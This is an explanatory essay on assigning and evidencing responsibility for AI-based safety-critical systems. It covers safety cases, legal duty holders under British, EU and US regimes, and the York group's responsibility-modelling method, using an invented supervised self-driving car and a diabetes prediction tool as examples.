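# Responsibility for AI-based safety-critical systems: safety cases and due diligence before and after an accident

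## Safety cases, due diligence and the meanings of responsibility

An AI-based safety-critical system uses AI to perform some or all of a human function, and its failure can harm people or the environment. Driverless cars, self-piloting inspection drones and software that reads medical images are typical examples. Before such a system goes into use, its makers or operators usually have to write a safety case, which argues that the system is safe enough. If it later hurts someone, people want to know who was responsible. Engineers have mostly dealt with the question of safety, and lawyers and philosophers with the question of responsibility. In the white paper *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (2025), Ryan, Porter and colleagues, a group of engineers, philosophers and lawyers at the University of York, try to bring the two together.

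Most of the AI at issue is machine learning, software that engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, an earlier preprint on the same subject, explain why this makes safety harder to argue. Nobody can write a complete specification for a task such as recognising road signs in typical British weather, so testers have no full list of what to test. The trained model is also opaque, in that engineers can measure how often it makes mistakes but usually cannot tell from its inner workings why it made one or when it will make another. The system's surroundings keep changing after testing ends, and some models keep adapting too.

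Makers of conventional avionics or car electronics who later have to defend their work can point to established good practice. This is harder for machine learning developers because there is little agreement on what good practice is, even though one public database already listed more than 400 AI standards when the York group consulted it.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted it after their own disasters. The reasoning was that companies know their technology best, so a regulator should set safety goals and leave the companies to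 work out how to meet them and to justify the result.

Take an invented car that drives itself through a city at 30 miles an hour while a trained driver supervises. It cannot brake hard by itself, so the plan for avoiding a collision is that the software warns and the driver brakes. At that speed the car covers about 13 metres a second, and under hard braking on a dry road it needs roughly 13 metres to stop. A very small safety case for it might look like this:

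- **Top claim:** the car is acceptably safe on these streets, in dry weather, with a trained driver supervising.
  - **Sub-claim about the warning:** the software warns the driver at least 3 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. *Evidence:* a report on track tests and simulated drives, with the warning time for each obstacle.
  - **Sub-claim about the driver:** the driver brakes within 1.5 seconds of a warning. *Evidence:* training records and the results of a reaction-time trial.

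The argument is how these fit together. The driver's reaction takes 1.5 seconds, and the braking distance equals about one second of travel at full speed. Together they use 2.5 of the 3 seconds available, leaving a margin of half a second. A regulator or independent assessor can challenge any step, for example by asking whether the track tests included cyclists at dusk or whether the drivers in the trial knew that a warning was coming. Real safety cases break their claims down much further but work in the same way.

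No amount of evidence brings the risk to zero. Suppose that in tests, 2 in 1,000 warnings came late, and that retraining the model cut this to 1 in 1,000. The engineers look for further improvements and find none that they could reasonably make (British law has its own test, whether a risk is as low as is "reasonably practicable"). Somebody has to accept the remaining risk, called the residual risk. The manufacturer describes and justifies it in the safety case, and a regulator who approves the car accepts it on that basis. The cyclist in the next lane is also exposed to it, without having been asked. For a diagnostic tool, Ryan and colleagues say that the clinician may also have to accept the risk.

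Despite their long history, safety cases have not been clearly shown to prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopted them because they looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. They also acknowledge that a safety case can become mere paperwork when its writers do not take the thinking behind it seriously.

### Four senses of "responsible"

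Suppose the car hits a cyclist. The software warned the driver 2.5 seconds ahead, half a second late. The driver braked 2 seconds later, also half a second late. The margin was just large enough to absorb either delay, but not both.

Asking who was responsible for this combines several questions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. His drinking was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he said the winter storms were. Doctors thought him sane enough to be responsible for his actions, courts found him legally responsible, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths. Hart distinguished role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility, and divided liability into legal and moral, as Karin Boxer explains in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.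 Capacity means the mental ability to understand and control one's actions. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the people involved have this ability and omits it. That leaves the four senses the York group uses: role, causal, legal and moral.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and obligations that come with a role. The driver's task was to watch the road and brake. The manufacturer had to test the software and train the driver. The software's task was to warn, but Porter and colleagues think it had no legal or moral duty to do so. No legal system treats an AI system as a person, and they think an AI system is not a moral agent either, because it cannot choose to act differently.

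Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one was at fault, so a storm or software can have it. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that cause. In the invented crash, the set includes the car's speed, the cyclist's position, the late warning and the late braking. Removing either delay would have let the car stop in time, so both delays are causes. The test does not rank them or establish fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused it, but he may well not be to blame.

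Legal liability exists when the law requires someone to pay compensation, obey an order or undergo punishment. Nobody can sue or prosecute the software, but the cyclist could sue the people and companies involved, most obviously for negligence. She would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. She might sue the driver for inattention and the manufacturer for doing too little about warnings that it knew could come late. If the driver was an employee, the employer might have to pay for the driver's negligence even if it was not negligent itself. A prosecutor generally has to prove a guilty state of mind, such as recklessness, as well as the act.

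Moral responsibility is harder to define. Porter and colleagues distinguish two senses of it: being the author of an act, so that others can reasonably ask for one's reasons, and deserving resentment or punishment for the act. In their white paper, Ryan and colleagues build on the first sense, which they call moral answerability. They think talk of blame can be too condemnatory for safety work, which depends on staff reporting mistakes without fear. They also point out that there is always some residual risk, so an accident does not by itself show that anyone behaved badly.

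A person is morally answerable for something if others can fairly ask her to justify it. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, explains that a person is answerable for her actions and many of her oversights because they reflect her judgement, unlike her height or her heartbeat. Whether she also deserves criticism depends on whether she violated a moral norm.

We can ask the driver why she braked late. If she was reading messages, she has no good answer and deserves blame. If she was watching a child on the opposite pavement, or the software had raised five false alarms in the past hour, she is just as answerable but less to blame, and perhaps not to blame at all. The engineers who released the software should also explain why they thought its warnings were good enough. Smith thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, while David Shoemaker,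 to whom she was replying, distinguishes three kinds. The engineering proposal seems to need only the weaker claim that we can ask people for their reasons before deciding whether to blame them.

### Strict liability and due diligence

A negligence claim is fault-based, so it fails unless the claimant shows a failure of care, whereas strict liability requires no such failure. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* gives the example of a company that is liable for harm from a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. If the law treats the car's late warning as a defect, the cyclist may be able to recover damages from the manufacturer however careful its engineers were. Criminal law also has strict offences, often regulatory, for which the prosecutor does not have to prove a guilty state of mind.

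In its general sense, "due diligence" is a standard of conduct that sets how much care a person or organisation in a given role should take to find and reduce risks. A legislature can turn that standard directly into a duty. The National Transport Commission's *A national in-service safety law for automated vehicles* (2021) describes an Australian plan to impose due diligence obligations on the executives of companies responsible for automated driving systems.

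Section 24 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates offences concerning information about the safety of automated vehicles. An accused person escapes conviction by proving that they "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid committing the offence. The Act allows up to five years in prison on the most serious route to conviction, although section 24 did not come into force when the Act became law. Section 26 offers a similar defence to the individual whom a company has nominated to answer for its information. That individual has to prove their own diligence, because the court must disregard the company's defence when deciding whether the company's offence can count against them.

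The practical difference is the burden of proof. The cyclist who sues the driver in negligence must prove that the driver was careless, whereas a company accused under section 24 must prove that it was careful, which will be difficult without records from the time.

### The proposal of Ryan and colleagues

Three problems recur in the literature on AI accidents. A responsibility gap occurs when an AI system contributes to a harm for which no person can properly be held responsible. A liability sink is a person, usually the operator, who absorbs blame for AI outputs that they did not create and could not properly check. The problem of many hands is that it is hard to determine who is responsible for an outcome when many people contributed to it.

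Ryan and colleagues want engineers to tackle these problems during development by recording responsibilities in the safety case alongside risks. The team draws diagrams that link people, institutions and AI components to their safety tasks. For the invented car, the team would have to ask who checks that the driver is still paying attention after two hours. If no one has that task, the team has found a missing safeguard while it can still add one.

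After an accident, lawyers can use the same document to work out where the risk got through and whose task it was to stop it. A court hearing a negligence claim may rely on industry standards, published guidance and expert witnesses to decide how much care each defendant owed. The York group argues that someone who actively assessed the risks, put safety procedures in place and followed the relevant guidance has taken reasonable measures. Since negligence is the failure to take such measures, it would be unreasonable to find that person liable. As evidence of reasonable measures, an engineer who worked on the car's warnings could produce the test report, the record of the retraining, and the signature of whoever accepted that 1 warning in 1,000 would still come late.

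The step about following guidance is the weak one for AI, because complying with a particular guideline proves less when experts do not agree on good practice. The white paper concludes that developers will need a strong case that they were diligent in reducing risk. The proposal also has little evidence behind it so far. Ryan and colleagues worked through two examples, a fatal crash in Arizona and a tool that predicts complications of diabetes, and the experts they discussed the approach with responded well. They had not yet run a formal study with safety practitioners or tried the method on a real system's safety case.

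The white paper states that the argument applies where liability rests on fault, and not to strict liability claims. The preprint mentions only in a footnote that liability can exist without fault, so a reader could come away thinking that a good record protects against any claim. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act on the physical world, similarly cautions that engineering duties such as tracking updates support accountability but do not determine legal liability. The engineer's records might defeat the cyclist's negligence claim, but the manufacturer might still have to compensate her for a defective product.

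## Identifying who owes which duty in law

A company cannot use a safety case to get rid of a legal duty. Suppose the law makes a car manufacturer responsible for keeping its software safe, and the manufacturer's safety case assigns that task to a supplier. The manufacturer still owes the duty, although it may be able to sue the supplier under their contract if the work goes wrong. A safety case can add duties, for example if the manufacturer promises that no supervising driver will work more than two hours without a break and the regulator makes that promise a condition of approval. The team writing the safety case therefore needs to list the duty holders, the people and organisations that owe each safety duty in law, before it shares out any work.

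To list who owes which legal duty, the team first records what the system does, where it operates and whether a human monitors it, because these facts determine which laws apply. The team then works through the system's design, sale, installation, daily use, updates and repairs. For each stage, it identifies whom the law binds, what standard they must meet, what documents they must produce, who reads those documents and whether a specific person must sign them. Duties can overlap between organisations, and an organisation can hold more than one role.

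The trained driver supervising the invented city car has all the duties of an ordinary driver in British law. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The supervisor is doing this, so the car is not legally driving itself. The car would also fall outside the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to regulate automated vehicles nationally. The bill starts at Level 3 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, and a car that needs constant supervision is at Level 2.

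Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, calls this the Level 2 loophole. In Brooks (2026), *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce*, he told Congress that Level 2 vehicles had been implicated in significantly more deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined. The comparison does not show that Level 2 vehicles are more dangerous per mile, because far more of them are on the road. But the bill's safety case requirement would not cover the vehicles involved in most of these deaths and injuries.

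### General duties at work in Great Britain

The supervised car still comes under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 if a company runs it as part of its business. Section 2 requires the company to protect its employees, including the supervisor. Section 3 requires it to protect other people its business puts at risk, such as a cyclist in the next lane. Both duties extend as far as is reasonably practicable, so the company must reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Section 6 places a similar duty on those who design, make, import or supply equipment for use at work. The supervisor has a personal duty under section 7 to take reasonable care.

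The Act does not require a safety case, but regulations for some industries, such as offshore oil and gas, do. Other employers with at least five employees must write down the main findings of their risk assessments, which inspectors can ask to see. Employers do not have to name a responsible person in advance. If the company commits an offence, section 37 also allows the prosecution of any director or manager who consented to it, connived at it or caused it by neglect.

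### The roles in the Automated Vehicles Act

Suppose the company improves the car until it can brake for itself and the person behind the wheel may read a book. The company can then ask the Secretary of State for Transport to authorise the car as self-driving. The car must be able to travel autonomously to "an acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Secretary of State judges this for particular places and conditions, so a car could pass on motorways but fail in city centres.

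Every authorised vehicle must at all times have an **authorised self-driving entity**, the person, normally a company, with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. A public register records its identity, so an injured cyclist can find out which company is responsible. Because the responsibility continues after authorisation, a safety case written for the launch will not be enough if a later update changes how the car drives.

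The authorisation also specifies whether each self-driving feature needs a **user-in-charge**, a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not driving while the feature is engaged. If the car runs a red light while the feature is engaged, the user-in-charge commits no offence, because the Act gives them immunity for how the car is driven. However, the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw the authorisation over the infraction without the company's agreement.

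The immunity has exceptions. The car may issue a transition demand, which requires the user to take control within a set period. A user who does nothing loses the immunity when that period ends. The user also remains responsible for some parking offences and unpaid tolls, and for matters unrelated to driving, such as insurance and children's seat belts.

The government must set requirements that, as far as it considers reasonably practicable, make this handover fair. Users, including those with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, and must deal safely with a user who never responds. The original invented car would fall far short of these requirements, because it gives 3 seconds' warning and then relies on the driver to brake. Its safety argument depends on a human response,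 but the Act requires an authorised car to stay safe without one.

When an authorisation is suspended, the vehicle also stops counting as authorised for the purpose of defining a user-in-charge, so the person behind the wheel loses the immunity that comes with that role. The Act therefore requires measures to reduce the chance that someone unknowingly uses a vehicle after its authorisation has changed. A team listing duty holders would need to know who notifies the user and what the car does if the notice does not arrive.

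A robotaxi may travel without a user-in-charge. For such journeys, the Act allows the government to license a **no-user-in-charge operator**, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. If a robotaxi stops in floodwater, the operator has to notice and send help, while the self-driving entity has to deal with whatever allowed the car to drive into the water. One company could hold both roles, but if two companies hold them, they need to agree who tells whom about the flood and how quickly.

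If an authorisation covers more than one self-driving feature, it must specify how each is switched on and off in a way that lets people work out which one, if any, is engaged at a given moment. After a crash, whether the person in the car was its driver or its user-in-charge could depend on which feature, if any, was engaged.

### The statement of safety principles

The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles is in effect, and the first statement needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament. On 17 June 2026, the Department for Transport opened a consultation on a draft statement (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). It proposed that automated vehicles should be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, the minimum that the Act allows. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

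The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, whose four-year review led to the Act, considered two alternatives to the "careful and competent" standard: a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and something safer overall than the average human driver. The "careful and competent" standard is higher than the average driver's, since average drivers include drunk and distracted ones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought the standard unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that setting one could delay vehicles that would save lives.

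The department's evidence that current technology is safe comes mostly from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. Waymo's peer-reviewed research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. The department acknowledged that this improvement is over average drivers and comes from one operator on American roads. Comparing the technology with careful and competent drivers would be harder because insurers and police do not keep separate crash statistics for them.

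The draft avoids that problem by describing behaviour. Its main principles cover vehicle control, hazard perception, traffic rules, interaction with other road users and adapting to conditions. Examiners can test these before authorisation, much as they test learner drivers. But the Act also requires the government to frame the principles with a view to making British roads safer overall. The department thinks careful and competent vehicles will achieve this. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about a whole fleet based on tests of individual vehicles. Section 38 requires the Secretary of State to assess the fleet's performance every year, so data should eventually be available to check the prediction.

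The principles guide the Secretary of State's decision and do not directly impose a duty on the self-driving entity. The department suggests that the regulator might also use them when deciding whether to investigate an incident or punish a company. The principles do not cover the handover to the user-in-charge, which the department leaves to other rules. This omission is awkward for a list of duty holders, because responsibility for the driving passes from a company to a person at the handover.

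### Type approval and the UN regulation

The Act's provisions on authorisation do not themselves require a safety case. The Law Commissions recommended that applicants submit one, and the government has yet to consult on the details of the authorisation process. A manufacturer will probably need a safety case anyway for type approval, the separate technical check that a vehicle must pass.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has developed a regulation on automated driving systems, which the Department for Transport expected to take effect in early 2027 if adopted. It requires "a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence" and a safety management system, which is the set of processes a manufacturer uses to find and control risks, including after the vehicle goes on sale. Authorities would also check whether the manufacturer's simulations, track tests and road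 tests were good enough to rely on. The aim is to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

The UN duty falls on the manufacturer, and the approval authority examines the safety case before the vehicle reaches customers. In Britain the authorised self-driving entity might be the company that wrote the driving software rather than the manufacturer. That company would then rely on a safety case it did not write, and it could not pass on its responsibility.

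### Clinical software in England

English health care already uses two linked safety cases. The standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys it, such as a hospital. Each organisation must keep a hazard log, assess the risk to patients and produce a clinical safety case report. The manufacturer gives its report to the hospital, which uses it to prepare its own.

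The manufacturer of a tool that predicts which diabetes patients will develop complications can test how often the predictions are wrong. Only the hospital can find out whether its records store kidney results in a different unit, or whether the warnings appear on a screen nobody checks at weekends. The manufacturer may also list "clinicians will review every prediction" as a protection against error. The tool's safety then depends on staff the manufacturer does not employ, and the hospital has to decide whether they have time for the reviews. If they do not, it should refuse the tool or find another protection, because otherwise the safety case relies on a task nobody can carry out.

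Each organisation must appoint a **clinical safety officer**, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who approves the safety case report. Unlike the Health and Safety at Work Act, the standards identify a particular person. They also require senior management to supply resources and competent staff, so the officer does not take on the whole responsibility by signing. NHS England was reviewing both standards in 2025, so a hospital starting a project should check that it has the current versions. If the tool counts as a medical device, the manufacturer must also comply with medical device law.

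### Providers and deployers in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act similarly distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. Most of their safety duties concern "high-risk" systems. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, make human oversight possible, prepare technical documentation and monitor the system after sale. The deployer must follow the instructions, watch how the system performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

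A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. If a hospital substantially modifies a high-risk diagnostic tool, for instance by retraining it on its own patients' data, the hospital may take on the provider's duties for the modified version. A safety case that still names the original supplier as provider would then be wrong.

The technical documentation required by the Act must contain much of what a safety case would, although the Act does not use that term. Authorities can demand to see the documentation, and for many medical devices an independent body reviews it before sale. The provider must also set out the responsibilities of its managers and other staff, and a named person signs the declaration that the system complies. The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that tells a junior doctor to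 check every output, but does not let the doctor overrule the tool, has not met that requirement.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties were to apply to uses such as emergency patient triage from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. The "digital omnibus", an amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Cars are largely outside this part of the Act, and its requirements are instead to be incorporated into vehicle approval law.

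### The SELF DRIVE Act in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, checks later. The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), which Representative Bob Latta introduced on 5 February 2026, would keep this arrangement but bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system without a safety case. The regulator would have to issue a standard by 30 September 2027 requiring a safety case for each version of the system, and the manufacturer would hand over the safety case on request.

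The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. The bill lists what the safety case must cover, including the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can drive, the hazard analyses, the response to a potential crash, the measured performance and the criteria the manufacturer used to accept that performance. Nothing on the list requires the manufacturer to name whoever applied those criteria, or anyone else.

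The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), which Representative Gus Bilirakis offered as a rewritten version of the bill, came close to addressing this. It allows a safety case to describe the manufacturer's safety management, including "each organizational role and responsibility", but makes this optional, along with how the manufacturer controls software updates and learns from near-misses. A company that expected a lawsuit would have an obvious reason to leave these elements out.

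Brooks objected that the safety case was a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". He was criticising a draft from January 2026, and the claim that they never have to turn it in is overstated, since his own testimony acknowledged that the regulator could demand the document. His complaint about self-grading applies equally to the bill as introduced. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, opposed that bill because nobody independent would verify a company's claims about an 80,000-pound driverless truck (TheTrucker.com, *OOIDA raises alarm on cybersecurity gaps in House bill over autonomous trucks*). The libertarian magazine Reason is usually sceptical of regulation, but its *Driverless Cars* (2026) also objected to manufacturers grading their own homework.

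Manufacturers already self-certify all American cars, but a conventional standard usually sets a measurable test, such as a stopping distance, which the regulator can repeat on a car it has bought. The law firm Sidley Austin pointed out in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* that the January draft instead used words such as "sufficient" and "appropriately", although existing law requires vehicle standards to be stated in objective terms. The introduced bill keeps much of this wording. If the regulator thought that a car did not respond appropriately to cyclists and the manufacturer disagreed, a court might have little basis for deciding who was right.

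The bill would also stop states from banning the sale of a system whose manufacturer has developed a safety case, even if no official has read the safety case. Brooks feared that the draft would also weaken injured people's claims. Under the introduced text, complying with the safety case requirement does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, and states keep their powers over traffic, insurance and vehicle registration. An injured cyclist could therefore still sue for negligence, but the safety case might not show who made the decision at issue.

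None of this is law. A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026 (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). The full committee still had no bipartisan agreement on it in June, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

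A separate measure for driverless trucks had more support. In May, the House transportation committee voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, which would require a safety case showing that a truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. Peters and colleagues explain that the bill would also count remote monitoring of a truck as driving time and have a committee consider how many trucks one person can safely be responsible for. These rules would protect the human supervisor as well as other road users, since a person watching too many screens will miss things and may then be blamed. But *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) reported that the full House had not voted on the bill by November and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress. The Trump administration is also developing its own requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, Claims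 Journal reported in July in *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

For now, much of the regulation comes from the states. California requires manufacturers to get permits for testing and for public use. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The law also requires a voice link through which emergency workers can reach a human operator. The SELF DRIVE Act would probably not affect the police notices, since it preserves state traffic law, but it might override the requirement for a permit to put cars on sale.

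### Naming an organisation or a person

| Regime | Main duty holder | Safety case | Who sees it | Named individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work Act (Great Britain) | Employer; equipment makers and suppliers; employees | Only under rules for certain industries | Inspectors | None in advance |
| Automated Vehicles Act (Great Britain) | Self-driving entity; operator if there is no user-in-charge | Authorisation details undecided | Register is public; the rest is undecided | One, nominated to answer for safety information |
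| DCB0129 (England) | Manufacturer | Yes | Deploying organisation | Clinical safety officer |
| DCB0160 (England) | Deploying organisation | Yes | Kept by that organisation | Clinical safety officer |
| AI Act (European Union) | Provider and deployer | Technical documentation instead | Authorities; sometimes an independent reviewer | Signatory of the declaration; people assigned to oversight |
| UN driving regulation | Manufacturer | Yes | Approval authority | Not settled by the outline above |
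| SELF DRIVE Act (United States, not law) | Manufacturer | Yes, for each version | Regulator, on request | None |
| California | Manufacturer | Permit application | State regulator | Police notices go to the manufacturer |

Most of these regimes place the main duty on an organisation. This suits an injured person, who needs a defendant with money, and it puts the duty on the body that controls the budget and the release date. But an investigator cannot tell from a company's name who decided that 1 late warning in 1,000 was acceptable. If the safety case does not record who decided this, each person involved can say that somebody else did.

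Naming an individual gives that person a reason to ask questions and a position from which to refuse approval. A clinical safety officer can hold up an unsafe product by refusing to approve a report, at least if managers cannot replace the officer with someone more agreeable. But the officer depends on engineers for test results and on managers for staff. If a patient is harmed because engineers left out a bad result or managers cut training, the officer is still the easiest person to identify, having signed the report.

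The fairest approach is to name people for decisions they had the power to make, and to record what the organisation gave them for making those decisions. The hospital with the diabetes tool might record that the clinical safety officer approved the warning threshold based on a particular test report. It should also record that she asked for a second nurse to review the warnings at weekends, and that the finance director refused.

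## Mapping responsibilities before deployment

The law may make a manufacturer responsible for the safety of a diabetes tool, but it rarely specifies who at the company should check the training data, or what they should do if they find a problem. Project managers usually assign these duties in a RACI table, where each row is a task and the letters show who is responsible for doing it, who is accountable for the result, who is consulted and who is kept informed.

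| Task | Safety engineer | Head of engineering | Hospital | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the safety case | R | A | C | I |
| Analyse the hazards | R | A | C | I |

In their white paper, Ryan and colleagues argue that such tables are too coarse for AI. Managers use them to give one person a large task, such as preparing the safety case, or to note who needs information. But the diabetes tool also depends on people outside the project. Clinics collected the training data over many years, and other companies wrote the software that processes it. Some AI systems also have no end user to list, and the four letters do little to help a court establish legal liability.

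A manager could partly answer this objection by adding rows for data collection and software testing, but the table would still not show that one task depends on the product of another. Nobody could therefore use it to trace a wrong prediction back to a gap in the patient records. The table also has no obvious place for a task that software performs.

### Actors, occurrences and resources

Ryan and colleagues instead propose a responsibility model, a diagram built from statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". They took this form from *Unravelling responsibility for AI* by Porter and colleagues. Anyone who uses it has to specify who was responsible, in which sense and for what. "The manufacturer is responsible for the crash" is too vague, because it could mean that the manufacturer helped to cause the crash, must pay for it or should explain its part in it.

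An actor is an individual, an institution or an AI system. If many people do the same job and their names are unknown, the diagram shows them as a single actor labelled "1..N".

An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. An asterisk marks the work of an AI system, so in the invented city car "warning of an obstacle*" is the software's job and "braking" is the driver's. Porter and colleagues count seven types: decisions, actions and omissions by AI systems, the same three by people and institutions, and consequences such as a collision or a death. Consequences matter after an accident because an injured cyclist sues over her injury rather than the late warning.

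The diagram also contains resources, which actors produce and use. A driver needs a collision warning immediately, whereas an engineer may consult a regulator's safety policy years after it is published. Resources can connect people who never meet, such as a nurse who enters a blood pressure reading in a patient database and an engineer who trains a model on it ten years later.

Four kinds of line join these elements:

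- **Responsible for** joins an actor to an occurrence, with a label for the sense of responsibility.
- **Uses** joins an actor to a resource or occurrence that the actor draws on, even if the actor could manage without it.
- **Subordinate to** shows that one actor has power over another, as a company has over its driver.
- **Association** covers other connections, such as the one between a test and its report.

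In the diagram, an AI system can have only two kinds of responsibility: a task role, because engineers can give it a job, and causal responsibility, because its output can contribute to harm. It can't have legal responsibility, because it is not a legal person, or moral responsibility, because Porter and colleagues think it has no choice about what it does. Other philosophers deny it moral responsibility because they think AI lacks consciousness, sentience or understanding.

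Someone who doubts all of these arguments could still use the diagram, because no court can order the software to pay damages. If a team has drawn a line for liability to an AI system, it needs to look for the people and institutions behind that system. Porter and colleagues are wary of any talk of transferring moral duties to AI, which a company could use to avoid its own.

Institutions can have every kind of responsibility, but Porter and colleagues think an institution's moral responsibility is ultimately that of its members. A line of moral responsibility that ends at "the manufacturer" is therefore provisional, though useful while nobody knows which individuals made the decision.

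### Drawing the planned model

The steps appear in the earlier preprint by Ryan and colleagues, who recommend that a team of specialists carry them out. For the city car, the team might include software engineers, a safety engineer, a lawyer and an experienced supervising driver.

The team begins with the car in use. It lists the actors on the road and at the depot, then what they do and what they need. The software warns, the driver brakes, and the company trains the driver and checks that she is paying attention. The team includes the legal duties it has already identified, and also the standards engineers follow as good practice, because ignoring a standard can lead to sanctions even if the law does not require it.

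The team then works back to development. The warning comes from a trained model, so people must have collected the images, labelled them and tested the result. The duties listed in *Physical AI* are a useful prompt here. For example, model developers should document a model's limitations and versions, integrators should check the interfaces between components, and maintenance providers should track updates. Working backwards also keeps the diagram manageable, because the team adds a development task only if something in use depends on it. Ryan and colleagues accept that nobody could record every decision that affects safety.

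Finally, the team labels each line and arranges everything into a diagram. In this planned model, every label is a form of role responsibility, which can be a task, a legal duty or a moral obligation. Some obligations, such as a company's obligation to let its staff report problems without fear, belong to a whole institution.

### Testing the plan with guidewords

A tidy diagram may still describe a plan that will not work, so the team goes through the occurrences and resources with a list of guidewords, which are prompts for ways that something could go wrong. The technique comes from HAZOP, the hazard and operability study that the chemical company ICI developed in the 1970s (Lock, Sommerville and Storer, *Responsibility Modelling*, 2011). For example, a chemical engineer might use the guideword "too much" to ask what would happen if too much of an ingredient entered a tank.

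For responsibilities, the problems are often different. Sommerville, in *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, was already using diagrams to look for responsibilities that nobody held or that the wrong actor held, and for actors who held too many. The preprint by Ryan and colleagues combines ideas of this kind with the HAZOP prompts into seven guidewords. Applied to the city car, they might lead to these questions:

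| Guideword | Question about the city car |
|---|---|
| Insufficient or partial | Did the track tests leave out cyclists at dusk? |
| Misassigned | Does the person who approves the test report know enough to judge it? |
| Overloaded | Does the driver have to log software faults while watching the road? |
| Duplicated or conflicting | Could the driver and the software try to steer in different directions? |
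| Missing | Does anyone check that the driver is still alert after two hours? |
| Early, late or out of order | What if the warning comes half a second late? |
| Incorrect | What if the software warns of an obstacle that is not there? |

For each problem, the team works out how it could affect safety and then changes the plan, perhaps by adding a task, moving one to a better-qualified actor or clarifying which of two people should do it. For example, if nobody checks the driver's attention, the company could ask a depot manager to watch a live video feed. The team should then apply the guidewords to the new task, since the manager may already have 30 other drivers to watch.

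Porter and colleagues suggest criteria for a fair role. The role should be clear, suit its context and demand effort in proportion to the risk. The actor must be able to perform it with the support available, and it must not conflict with the actor's other duties. For example, it is unrealistic to expect a human to take over an automated car instantly. It is also unfair to order an engineer to meet a launch date if the only way to do so is to release an unsafe car.

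### What changes when a task goes wrong

The team next draws one or more analysed models, which are copies of the plan with particular failures added. For each failure, the team writes the guideword in front of the occurrence and changes the line's label from a role to the kind of responsibility the failure would create.

In the invented crash, the software warned the driver half a second late and she braked half a second late. The team changes "Warning of an obstacle*" to "(late) warning of an obstacle*" and the software's task role to causal responsibility. It also changes "Braking" to "(late) braking" and records the driver as morally answerable for it, because she contributed to the crash and others can fairly ask her why. If a court found her negligent, the team would add a line for civil liability.

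Nobody in the diagram is answerable for the late warning yet. If the team stopped here, the driver would look like the only person with anything to explain, and could become a liability sink. So the team extends the diagram back to the engineers who tested the software and the manager who accepted that 1 warning in 1,000 would come late. A warning that never came would need a separate model, because the driver might then have had no chance to brake in time. Anyone who performed their task properly keeps their original label, even though the crash happened.

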